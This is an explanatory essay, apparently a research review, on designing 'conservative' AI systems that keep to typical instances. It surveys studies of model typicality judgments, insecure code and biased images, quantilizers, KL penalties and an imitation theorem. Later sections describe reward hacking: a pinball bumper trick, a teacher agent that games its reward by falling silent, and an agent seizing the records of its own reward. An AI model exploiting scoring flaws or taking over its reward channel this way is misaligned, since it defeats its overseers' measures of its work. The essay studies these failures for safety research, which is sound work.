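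The researchers then measured how close each item was to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, but 0.38 for BERT, an older and much smaller model built to represent text rather than write it. The stages of processing that separated categories best matched people's typicality ratings less closely.

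A conservative system needs the ability these models lacked. Knowing that a penguin is a bird doesn't help it prefer robins, because an edge case is by definition still a member of the category.

But the test may understate what the models represent. The word "bird" also appears in phrases such as "early bird", so its embedding may not lie at the centre of the embeddings for kinds of bird. Rosch and Mervis compared each item with the other members of its category, and doing the same with embeddings could give higher figures. Shani and colleagues also needed access to the models' internals, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Still, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues report in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* that earlier studies of embeddings found correlations of only 0.29 to somewhat above 0.40.

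Probability has done little better on narrower categories. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, and gave eight open models the same task. They ranked the answers by how readily each came up. The best-matching model had the same top answer as people for only 25% of the things.

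Some of these differences hardly matter. For dogs, three of that model's top five answers matched people's, but it listed the beagle and the Siberian husky instead of the dachshund and the chihuahua. The invented answers are more worrying. About 18% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, the most reliable model in this respect, did not occur in a large collection of Italian text. Llama extended "Douglas fir" to a nonexistent "white Scotch fir", and a five-armed candelabrum to one with 13 arms. A model trained on text learns to produce phrases that resemble ordinary ones in form, but these describe things nobody has seen.

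Pedrotti and colleagues also used probability directly. They took the answers that people gave most and least readily, such as a glass tumbler and a shot glass, and checked which one the model gave the higher probability as "a type of glass". Guessing would be right half the time. The best model was right for 73% of things that have few kinds and 61% of things that have many. The test measures familiarity more than central tendency, because it relies on what people think of first, and models trained mostly on English may be at a disadvantage in Italian. But a filter that gets the order wrong for more than a quarter of such pairs could not be trusted to pick out ordinary objects.

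### Asking a model for its ratings

Asking a model for a rating, as psychologists ask people, is simpler and works much better. Gupta and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer as a 35-year-old from a given country and rate items in eight categories from 1 to 10. They compared its ratings with how often people in that country had named each item when asked for examples of its category.

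| Country and language | Who supplied the examples | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|
| France, French | 200 students | 0.74 |
| United States, English | 246 adults | 0.69 |
| Germany, German | 20 people | 0.46 |
| Spain, Spanish | 284 students | 0.44 |
| Portugal, Portuguese | More than 300 children | 0.17 |

The Portuguese figure is weak evidence against the model, because the model was imitating an adult while the examples came from children. Its answers in German and Spanish do suggest a bias, since they agreed better with Americans (above 0.58) than with Germans or Spaniards. That comparison used fewer items, about ten per category. The countries' own lists also differed, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.71, and hardly agreed about vegetables. A system with a single measure of typicality would therefore be wrong about vegetables in at least some of these countries.

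Studies from 2026 also find good agreement on ratings, at least for the better models. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compares models' and people's ratings of how likely a member of a category is to have some feature. Individual models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.85, but averages over groups of models reached 0.79 to 0.87. A designer could therefore improve a filter by averaging several models' ratings.

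In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how models understand abstract concepts, models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions of meaning. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against a ceiling of about 0.87 set by agreement among people. When models had to list a concept's properties themselves, the best score was about 0.38 against a ceiling of 0.97. Rosch and Mervis calculated central tendency from lists of this kind, so a designer who used models to do the same would be relying on the models' weaker skill. Models may do better on concrete concepts, such as burritos and screwdrivers, than on abstract ones.

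A conservative planner has to judge events as well as objects. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked people and models about everyday events. One example was how likely someone who thanks their boss is to mean it, or to be in tears. They tested ten models in 28 set-ups and measured agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 on both the events meant to be typical (0.43) and those meant to be atypical (0.51).

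Chi and colleagues conclude that models mostly do not share people's knowledge of which events are typical. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because kappa is low when nearly all the answers are the same. If people and a model each called 90% of events likely, and agreed on 88% of all events, kappa would be 0.33. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may also match people's judgments better.

The models' inconsistency is harder to excuse. Chi and colleagues asked the models about the same events again in a short conversation about a named person. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning gave the same answer more than 80% of the time for both kinds of event. People are also sensitive to wording. When a speaker in the conversation said "And hey, guess what, she meant it!", participants tended to infer that she usually doesn't mean it. If a system describes its own plans to whatever judges their typicality, its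 wording could determine whether a plan passes.

### Familiar pictures with something wrong

The studies so far test whether a model can rank items by typicality, but a filter must also detect when something that looks typical is wrong. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested programs that judge how well a picture matches a written request. One request asked for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture showed a cockroach and one branch, and the wrong one showed a cat but did not meet the condition about the branch. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each program preferred the correct picture.

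| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human raters | 91 | 86 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 51 | 54 |
| ImageReward, trained on human preferences | 52 | 48 | 62 |
| CLIPScore, based on embeddings | 25 | 28 | 32 |

Roy and colleagues counted ties as mistakes, so GPT-5's results could mean that it often missed the branch and had no bias toward cats. CLIPScore did much worse than chance, which suggests that it favored the wrong picture because the subject was more typical. A filter with this bias would be dangerous because it could accept a poisoned burrito, which is typical except for the poison. Training can help. A judge that Roy and colleagues trained on 12,000 pairs of this kind chose the correct picture in 91 to 98% of cases, though they present it only as a first remedy and not as a general-purpose judge.

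Unusual surroundings cause a different mistake. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested how well vision models recognize an object when the things around it are not its usual neighbours. They scored how typical a pair of objects a and b is by how often both appear in the same picture:

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / (−log p(a, b))

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the objects appear together as often as they would by chance. If toasters and microwaves each appeared in 1% of pictures and appeared together in 0.5%, their score would be 0.74.

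On ordinary photographs, the models' recognition scores were 5 to 11 points lower when objects appeared with atypical neighbours. Training on more data did not close the gap, which was 9.5 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and 11 points for OpenCLIP, trained on about 2 billion. Gairola and colleagues also generated scenes with combinations of objects that never occur in a standard set of training photographs. People named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and 97.3% of scenes with the new combinations, while the model DINOv3 fell from 98% to 67%.

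These results suggest that a filter might fail to detect an object because it is out of place, such as a knife in a toy box, and then judge the whole scene to be ordinary. This would be worse than rejecting ordinary things in odd places, which is a nuisance but fairly safe.

Gairola and colleagues reduced the problem by pasting objects into training pictures where they don't belong. DINOv3 then named the main object in the strange scenes 97% of the time, almost as often as people did. The improvement was smaller on ordinary photographs, where the gap fell from 5.5 points to 3.9. Pasting objects in at random achieved most of the improvement, so designers would not have to foresee which odd combinations matter. They would still have to train on some odd combinations, whereas the conservative proposal starts from ordinary examples.

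## When the typical instance is harmful

The argument's second premise is that typical instances are acceptable. If that premise is false, even a system that knew exactly what people call typical would be unsafe. The original proposal contains a counterexample. Arbital's conservative planner may make people smile by giving them heroin, an existing drug, and this would meet every condition the proposal sets.

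A fair objection to the heroin example is that heroin is an existing cause of smiles but not a typical one, and "existing" is a much weaker condition. Most smiles come from things like jokes and good news, so a planner that went by frequency would rank heroin far below them. That planner would still have a milder version of the same problem, because flattery, alcohol and jokes at someone else's expense are also common ways to make people smile. They belong on a list of causes of smiles because they work, whether or not anyone should use them.

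### What the label "burrito" leaves out

When designers choose examples because they belong to a category, the examples carry whatever harms are common in that category. Yudkowsky hoped that designers could show a system burritos "which happen not to be poisonous or have any other problems". The word "happen" is important because a person who labels something a burrito has confirmed only that it is a burrito.

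Suppose that 5% of burritos carry a pathogen nobody has detected, and that the contaminated ones are otherwise just like the rest. A system that makes typical burritos in the typical way will then contaminate about 5% of them, or 50,000 in a million. If contamination is related to typicality, the rate changes according to Bayes' rule:

P(harmful | typical) = P(harmful) × P(typical | harmful) / P(typical)

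Suppose that 5% of all burritos are contaminated and half of all burritos are typical. If the pathogen is mainly in exotic fillings, so that only 20% of contaminated burritos are typical, the contamination rate among typical burritos falls to 2%. If it is in the most popular lettuce, so that 80% of contaminated burritos are typical, the rate rises to 8%. Keeping to typical instances therefore protects people only from harms that are rarer among typical instances than among the rest.

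Collecting more examples can make this worse. The chance that five sample burritos are all clean is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so a narrow boundary around them may exclude the pathogen by luck if the system can represent it. With 100 samples, that chance falls to 0.6%, so the designers will almost certainly have labelled some contaminated burritos as good, and the boundary will have to include them.

Designers could screen the examples first. A test that caught 90% of the contaminated burritos would cut the rate to about 5,200 in a million. But the improvement would come from the test, not typicality, and people can only test for harms they know about.

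### Passwords and the danger of being common

A password becomes less safe as more people use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) tell services to compare every new password with a list of "commonly used, expected, or compromised" ones, and to make the user choose another if it is on the list. Services limit how many wrong guesses anyone can make, so attackers try the most likely passwords first. A string such as "123456" is weak mainly because so many people have chosen it. If they all switched to another string, attackers would start trying that one first.

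AI systems also produce common passwords. For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. It gave only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times, so an attacker who tried that one first would have been right 36% of the time. The passwords still looked strong. They mixed capitals, digits and symbols, and strength calculators rated one of them at around 100 bits, which would mean that an attacker needed about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses.

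None of the 50 passwords used the same character twice. If the characters were random, only about a quarter of 16-character passwords would have no repeats. Irregular suggests that Claude avoided repeats because they look less random. The model seems to have produced what people imagine a strong password looks like. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 began nearly all its passwords with a "v". Newer models may do better. Raising the temperature was not enough to fix the problem, since at the highest setting Claude allows, its most common password still appeared twice in ten attempts.

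A conservative planner could have avoided this mistake. Software normally makes passwords with a random number generator, which a coding agent can run with one command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually ran one when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but not when Irregular asked it to "suggest" one. So a typical method can produce a result that is safe because it is unusual, and a designer who also demands typical results would lose that safety.

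### Code that repeats familiar flaws

Programmers copy from one another, so common code contains common mistakes. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six AI coding agents 450 tasks based on 150 real security flaws. The instructions described what each program should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether it resisted a real attack. The agents wrote working programs for 74 to 91% of the tasks, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote programs that were both working and secure for only 25%.

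These figures probably make the agents' everyday code look worse than it is, because Wu and colleagues chose places where real programmers had already made mistakes and favoured the difficult ones. Security experts examined 20 failures by each agent and found that Claude Fable 5 often reproduced familiar published code, including the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often rewrote the original program from memory and repeated the flaw too. Copying explains only some of the failures, because other agents failed differently. Kimi-K3, for example, left out any defence that the instructions didn't spell out.

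Familiar code also contains familiar precautions. The agents produced working, secure programs in 34% of attempts when the danger was a memory error, but in fewer than 1% when the danger was revealing information to the wrong person. Wu and colleagues point out that careful programmers routinely check memory bounds, whereas the code itself doesn't show which information to withhold.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, directly tested whether agents imitate the code around them. They removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects and asked agents to fill each gap. Each task had two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one and less secure in the other. All five agents did worse in the less secure version, by 25 to 49 percentage points (35 on average). GPT-5.6 Sol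 avoided the flaw 91% of the time when the surrounding examples were secure and 42% of the time when they were insecure.

In a second experiment, the agents wrote new web applications in a folder that already contained others, which they didn't need to use. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 points on average compared with having none, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Sun and colleagues also told the agents to follow the structure and style of the existing code, which is close to telling them to be conservative. For the model GLM 5.3, this doubled the harm from insecure applications, from 4.5 points to 9. It also increased the benefit from secure ones, so the quality of a conservative coder's work would depend on the code around it.

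When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review the insecure code they had just written for the C and C++ projects, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 25% to 46%. More than half of the tasks still ended without a working, secure program, but the gain came from asking about security, and nothing would lead a system that only matches examples to do that.

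### Typical portraits

A single picture of a male scientist is harmless, but thousands of pictures in which nearly every scientist is a man may do harm. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, to make 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. None of the requests mentioned gender, but software classified 76% of the people as men. The table compares some of the results with US employment figures. The last column gives the range across the four versions.

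| Occupation | Women in the workforce (%) | Women in the pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 8 | 0–6 |
| Programmer | 22 | 0–3 |
| Scientist | 48 | 1–18 |
| Teacher | 74 | 17–55 |
| Social worker | 82 | 20–55 |

Aiming for the typical can exaggerate a small difference, as the example of scientists shows. A system that picked scientists at random from the workforce would show men 52% of the time. If it always picked the more common gender, it would show men every time, and the generators came close to that. The overall figure of 48% women does combine very different fields, though. Women make up about 20% of physicists and about 75% of psychologists.

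But exaggeration of the workforce's pattern can't explain the images of social workers, because most real social workers are women and three of the four versions mostly drew men. The generators learned from pictures and captions rather than employment records, and what is typical in that data need not be typical of the workforce. A designer who relied on such a model for typical instances would get the bias of its base distribution, perhaps without knowing what that distribution was.

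In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) made a typical portrait for each of 40 descriptions. They had SDXL, one of the same versions, generate many faces for each description, lined the faces up, and took the median colour at every point. Software classified only six of the 40 composites as women. The composites for criminals and marginalized people had darker skin than the others, while those for white-collar workers had lighter skin. One of the six women was the social worker, although Gupta and Brown found that SDXL drew about 80% of social workers as men. The two teams used different prompts and settings, and Gupta and Brown report that the wording of prompts made a large difference.

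Evidence that generators repeat stereotypes is stronger than evidence that they exaggerate them. *BAFIS* (2026) found gender bias in pictures of occupations, but no more than in German labour statistics. Some commercial generators may be less biased. In a small test by Gupta and Brown on five occupations, 68.5% of pictures from OpenAI's GPT-image-1 showed men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models.

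Generated faces are also unusually attractive. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) studied 27 generators with prompts that never mentioned looks. People rated faces from 23 of them often enough for a comparison with photographs of real people. Faces from all 23 scored higher on average, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point attractiveness scale. A request for an ordinary person thus produces someone better-looking than ordinary people, much as participants in Bear and Knobe's study considered a sweeter-than-average grandmother more typical.

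Alvero and colleagues then ran a hiring simulation with 570 people. Participants who had seen very attractive generated faces rated real candidates as less trustworthy and less hireable, and advanced fewer of them to an interview. Retouched photographs of real people had no such effect. The researchers chose generated faces with especially high ratings, so average ones might have a smaller effect. A reviewer who checked the pictures one at a time would miss this harm, because it falls on people who aren't in them.

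### Advice that almost everyone trusted

Parents in many countries once put babies to sleep on their fronts because books and doctors told them to. Front sleeping is now known to be a major cause of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of a baby. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, reviewed 83 books and pamphlets on infant care and 40 studies of the risk.

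An early warning came in 1944, when the New York pathologist Abramson noted that two-thirds of the babies who had suffocated were lying face down, although babies usually slept in other positions at the time. A short-lived campaign against front sleeping followed. The paediatrician Woolley covered babies' faces with blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under a rubber sheet. Woolley rejected the suffocation theory and also objected that it made parents feel guilty.

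Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in its 1955 edition and on their fronts in 1956. Spock later argued that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit. The book sold about 50 million copies between the 1950s and the 1990s, according to *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article*. Other authors repeated the argument, and some books recommended front sleeping until 1988.

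By 1970, two studies had compared babies who had died with healthy ones. In their pooled data, the odds of sleeping on the front rather than the back were 2.9 times as high among the babies who died. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 7.47, but it excluded 1, the value for no difference. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a systematic review at that point might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK, and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

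In 1950, when putting babies to sleep on their fronts was new, a conservative system would have helped by following existing practice and keeping them on their backs or sides. But a system trained on the advice of 1975 would have accepted front sleeping as normal. Negligence law has a similar difficulty with people who defend their actions by saying that everyone in their trade does the same.

The popularity of front sleeping also made it look safer than it was, because families who follow medical advice tend to have babies at lower risk anyway. In a hypothetical population where front sleeping triples every baby's risk, 1 baby in 1,000 from low-risk families dies when sleeping on the back and 3 die when sleeping on the front. In high-risk families, the figures are 2 and 6. If only the low-risk families follow advice to use the front, a researcher will see 3 deaths per 1,000 on the front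 and 2 on the back, so the risk will seem only 1.5 times as high. If doctors reverse the advice and again only the low-risk families follow it, the researcher will see 6 deaths per 1,000 on the front and 1 on the back, so the risk will seem six times as high. Real studies show the same pattern, with an odds ratio for front sleeping of 2.95 before the advice changed and 6.91 afterwards.

### Are familiar harms at least limited?

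A defender of conservatism can accept all of these cases and still reasonably argue that typicality could guard against catastrophe, even if it does nothing about ordinary harm. Familiar harms are mostly known and limited, and people can often recover from them, while a strange new plan might do unlimited harm. In Yudkowsky's example, designers tell a system to keep its impact low, but their measure of impact has a loophole, and the system plans to turn all the matter it can reach into pink cars, taking stars apart for materials. Nobody has ever taken a star apart, so a conservative planner wouldn't do it automatically. It might still give someone heroin, which would be terrible for that person, but humanity would survive.

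This reply has some statistical support. If people have eaten n similar burritos and none has caused a catastrophe, they can be 95% confident that the chance per burrito is below about 3/n. After a billion uneventful burritos, that limit is 3 in a billion. But a system that then made a trillion more could cause up to 3,000 catastrophes without contradicting the evidence. Past safety is reassuring only about amounts similar to those people have already tried. For example, burning coal was a normal way to heat a house long before anyone worried about its effect on the climate.

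Designers could include quantity among the features the planner uses to judge typicality. Nobody has ever given heroin to a billion people, so a plan to do that would be atypical even if each dose were ordinary. This is a sensible addition that would stop a single enormous plan, but it wouldn't stop a million copies of the system from each carrying out a small, ordinary plan unless something also tracked the total.

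Copying one instance many times also concentrates the risk. If a million burritos come from separate kitchens, and each has an independent 5% chance of contamination, almost certainly between 49,300 and 50,700 will be contaminated. If a system instead copies one of those burritos a million times, including any pathogens, there is a 95% chance that nobody gets sick and a 5% chance that a million people do. The average is 50,000 in both cases, but only the copying system could poison everyone at once. Passwords already have this problem. If a million servers got their passwords from Claude, and the most common password made up the same 36% that Irregular measured, guessing it would open 360,000 of them.

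In software, today's output can become tomorrow's example. Sun and colleagues warn that each new flaw may serve as a template for others, and their figures allow a rough estimate of how bad this could get. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9% of the time among secure examples and 58% among insecure ones. Suppose that every failure leaves a flaw, and that the failure rate rises in proportion to s, the share of existing code that is insecure. New code is then insecure at the rate

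0.09 + 0.49s

If the agent's code gradually replaces everything else, s settles at about 18%, where it equals this rate. On these assumptions, imitation doubles the rate of flaws but doesn't send it to 100%. This gives some support to the claim that familiar harms are limited, though the number of flaws would still grow with the amount of code.

The reply is weaker for harms that nobody has recognised. Parents who chose front sleeping did not know it was dangerous, and 50,000 deaths is limited only in comparison with the end of humanity. Society did recover, in the sense that the advice changed and parents followed it. This leaves a narrower version of the second premise, that a familiar kind of action is unlikely to cause a new kind of catastrophe if it is done about as often as people already do it and in as many different ways.

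The variety also helps people recover from harmful norms. Researchers could discover the danger of front sleeping because some parents had ignored the books and put their babies on their backs. If an AI system had advised every family to follow the books and every family had obeyed, researchers would have had no back-sleeping babies to compare with the ones who died.

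## Whether a powerful search can find danger among typical instances

Even if a system can recognize typical instances and nearly all of them are acceptable, the argument depends on a third premise, that a search among them will not find one of the few that are dangerous. If one in a million typical burrito recipes would kill whoever ate it, a system that picked a recipe at random would run a risk of one in a million. A system that looked for the recipe with the longest shelf life might run a much higher risk, because whatever keeps a burrito fresh for a year may also make it deadly, and the system would always choose the deadly recipe if it lasted longest.

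### Loopholes in a conservative concept

Yudkowsky warned in the Arbital entry that once designers rely on conservatism to prevent disasters, it becomes "mission-critical" and has to work "with no loopholes". A flaw in conservatism may do little harm if there are other safeguards, but if it is the only one, a strong search for a high score is also a search for the flaw. Yudkowsky thought the idea of conservatism might be simple enough to have no loopholes, but was not sure.

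One of his suggestions was to treat an instance as exceptional, and therefore not conservative, if it was the only otherwise conservative one with some special property that the search was looking for. If 10,000 ordinary recipes keep for two to five days and one keeps for a year, the system would treat that one as exceptional and leave it out, even if nobody had thought of dangerous preservatives in advance.

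Read literally, the rule rejects too much. Some recipe is always the cheapest, so a system looking for cheap recipes would have to reject its first choice for being the only one with that property, then reject the next cheapest for the same reason. The rule would need to take into account the size of the gap, since a recipe that costs one cent less than the others is no cause for alarm. The rule can also reject too little. If two recipes keep for a year, neither is the only one that does, so the rule would not reject either on that ground.

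Yudkowsky also raised the problem that any event the system plans is special because the system planned it. Of all the ordinary burritos someone could make tomorrow, the system has chosen only one. A rule that counted being chosen as a special property would reject every plan. Designers could tell the system to ignore facts about its own choices, but those facts sometimes matter. Buying a particular share is ordinary, but if a million people follow the system's advice, its choice of share could move the price.

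### Choosing at random from the best options

Taylor proposed using a weaker search instead, called a quantilizer. *Quantilizers* (2016) introduced it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarized the work before it was published.

1. Start with a base distribution over actions, such as everything a person might do in the situation, weighted by how likely they are to do it.
2. Rank the actions by expected score.
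3. Keep the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability.
4. Choose one of them at random, in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

With q at 1, the system simply imitates people. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among things people might do. If there are 1,000 equally likely plans and q is 0.01, the system keeps the best ten and chooses each with a probability of one in ten. Each of those plans is then 100 times as likely as it was before, and in general no action can become more than 1/q times as likely. As long as harm is never negative, this gives a limit on the average:

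expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

For this to hold, the designers only need to know that harm is rare in the base distribution, not which actions are harmful.

Suppose one in a million of the actions people would take is catastrophic. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000. The risk reaches that level only if all the catastrophic actions are among the best-scoring 1%. If they are equally common at every score, the risk stays at one in a million.

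Suppose 1% of traders manipulate the market and make more money than anyone else. A quantilizer that selects for profit with q = 0.01 will keep only the manipulators' trades, so it will manipulate the market every time. This is consistent with the formula, since 100 times 1% is 100%. A quantilizer offers no protection against a harm this common in the base distribution.

*When to use quantilization* explains why no other method can give a better guarantee for the same increase in an action's probability. If a system makes some action much more likely than it was, all the hidden harm might come from that action. This is a problem for a design that may seem more natural, where the system maximizes its score plus a bonus for typicality. Such a system usually settles on a single best action and takes it every time. If people take that action once in 1,000 cases, the system makes it 1,000 times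 as likely. Typicality is therefore safer as a limit on how much more likely an action can become than as a bonus.

The guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee holds only if actions cannot be enormously better than their scores suggest. If they can be, people's rare, low-scoring actions may have hidden benefits that make up for the hidden harm of their high-scoring ones. A quantilizer would drop the low-scoring actions and keep the harmful high-scoring ones. If both the hidden benefits and the hidden harms are unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

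Carey tested quantilizers on three video games with flawed scores. The pinball score, for example, rewarded a trick in which the player traps the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely. In all three games, the quantilizers did better by the true standard than agents that maximized the flawed score, but they rarely did better than plain imitation. With q at 0.01, a quantilizer clearly beat the imitator at making a simulated leg hop forward. In pinball and in a game about driving a car up a hill, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. A shortage of examples is probably one difficulty. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so keeping the best 1% would leave about four to learn from.

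### Holding a system close to a reference

Nobody has a list of everything people might do with the probability of each. The nearest thing is a language model that has learned to predict what people write. When developers train such a model further with rewards, they often hold it close to the original with a limit or penalty on the KL divergence:

KL(new ‖ original) = Σ new(x) × log[new(x) / original(x)]

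Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If the original model does something once in 22,000 cases and the new one always does it, the divergence is about 10 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 diverges from its base distribution by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

A KL penalty does not stop a search from choosing badly among typical outputs. *GARDO* (2025), which deals with image generators, uses a known formula for the best trade-off between score and penalty. From it one can work out how the chances of two outputs x and y compare:

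new(x) / new(y) = [original(x) / original(y)] × exp[(score(x) − score(y)) / β]

Here β is the weight of the penalty. If the two outputs are equally likely under the original model, the first factor is 1, and only the difference in their scores makes one more likely than the other. With β at 0.1, an output that scores 0.5 points higher becomes about 148 times as likely as the other. If the worse output scores higher, typicality cannot correct the mistake, because both are equally typical.

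A mistake in the score can also be so large that the penalty hardly matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme mistakes are not vanishingly rare, a system can reach any average score, however high, with almost no KL divergence from the original system, while being no more useful.

Suppose the original model gives a particular nonsense answer once in a billion answers, and the scoring function mistakenly awards it a million points. A system that gives this answer once in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the original, scores about 1,000 points higher on average. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.013 nats. A reviewer who read 100 of its answers would probably see nothing wrong.

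The same paper shows that a KL penalty is compatible with very good results if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, programs that score a language model's answers, and found that the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of these models would overrate. The best text they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by more than 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03. They caution that in practice errors are probably related to quality, and that future rewards may have heavier tails.

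### Why an imitator can't rule out simple acts

So far we have assumed that the base distribution is correct. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied the case where it is only a model trained to imitate people its designers trust. They found that the model must assign some probability to simple acts that those people would never perform.

Suppose a model has observed a billion steps of human behaviour. One hypothesis is that people will keep behaving as they have. Another is that they will do so until something happens for the first time, and then press one button forever. Both hypotheses fit the observations equally well, so that evidence doesn't favour the first. The only reason to prefer it is that it has a shorter description.

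Cohen and colleagues studied an ideal imitator that gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If the extra clause about the button takes 20 bits, the second hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the weight of the first, however long the model has watched. A preference for simple rules allowed 9⁹⁹⁹ in Yudkowsky's example of the seven numbers, and here it keeps simple but absurd behaviour among the possibilities.

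An agent that seeks reward can exploit that one-in-a-million probability. If pressing the button earns a high reward, the agent can start to press it when the new event occurs. Making the first press certain adds about 14 nats to the agent's divergence from the imitator. Each press is further evidence for the second hypothesis, so the imitator soon expects the button to be pressed, and further presses add almost nothing.

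Theorem 1 in the paper makes this precise. Take any event E that has never happened before, and any expected score v below the best possible. Once E happens, there is a way of acting that scores more than v and whose KL divergence from the imitator is less than a fixed multiple of

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, d is a small constant, and U is the function that scores outcomes. In the last term, ξ is the probability that the imitator assigned to everything that has happened so far. Choosing v so that the product is easy to compute makes the whole term small. The sum is small when both the score and the event are simple. It does not depend on how long the agent keeps acting or on how safe the trusted people are.

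More training data hardly helps. It can raise K(E) only by including simple events, so that they are no longer new. But there are always simple events that haven't happened yet, such as the trillionth step of an agent's life. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The agent can also wait for such an event. KL divergence adds up over time, so an agent that has imitated people exactly until then still has its whole KL budget.

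This is dangerous because the best way to get reward may also be simple to describe. An agent could take control of whatever records its reward and set the reward to the maximum from then on. No trusted person would do that, but a sufficiently capable agent might. Cohen and colleagues assume that scores close to the maximum are unacceptably risky, and the theorem is alarming only where that assumption holds.

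The problem arises partly because training keeps only the person's KL divergence from the imitator small, not the imitator's divergence from the person. Suppose a trusted person never presses the button, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The person's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes presses the button. Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the base model with a more cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

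### The silent teacher

To test whether anything like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's replies, and the teacher's reward was another program's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each reply sounded. Mixtral was also the base model, and the teacher could not depart from it by more than a fixed number of nats over the whole conversation. Three training runs had a limit of 20 nats and four had a limit of 10, though the researchers discarded one of those four because the agent had not learned to earn much reward.

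The teacher stopped talking. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Silent exchanges are also short, so many of them fit into a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). If an ordinary exchange took 32 tokens and earned 0.9, eight would fit and earn 7.2 in total. If a silent exchange took 8 tokens, 32 would fit and earn 16.

The agents used most of their KL budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a higher probability to more silence, so continuing used little of the budget, as in the theorem. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which allowed even more empty replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing, and the teacher was silent less consistently.

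Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compare pairs of conversations. The table gives the winner of each comparison and how often it won.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 85% | Mixtral, 71% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 89% | Mixtral, 96% |
| The 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82% | 10-nat, 86% |

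If an imitator were perfect, a budget of 10 nats would let an agent always do something that happens in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep saying nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but was more than 10 nats from actual people.

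The experiment supports only part of the argument. In it, an agent used its budget to switch a model of people to simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. This does not show that the best way to earn reward is generally simple, because silence is simple anyway and happened to earn high reward in this case. The theorem is about an ideal imitator that no computer can run exactly, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their systems were too weak to show the full failure. The harm was also mild, since the student was a program.

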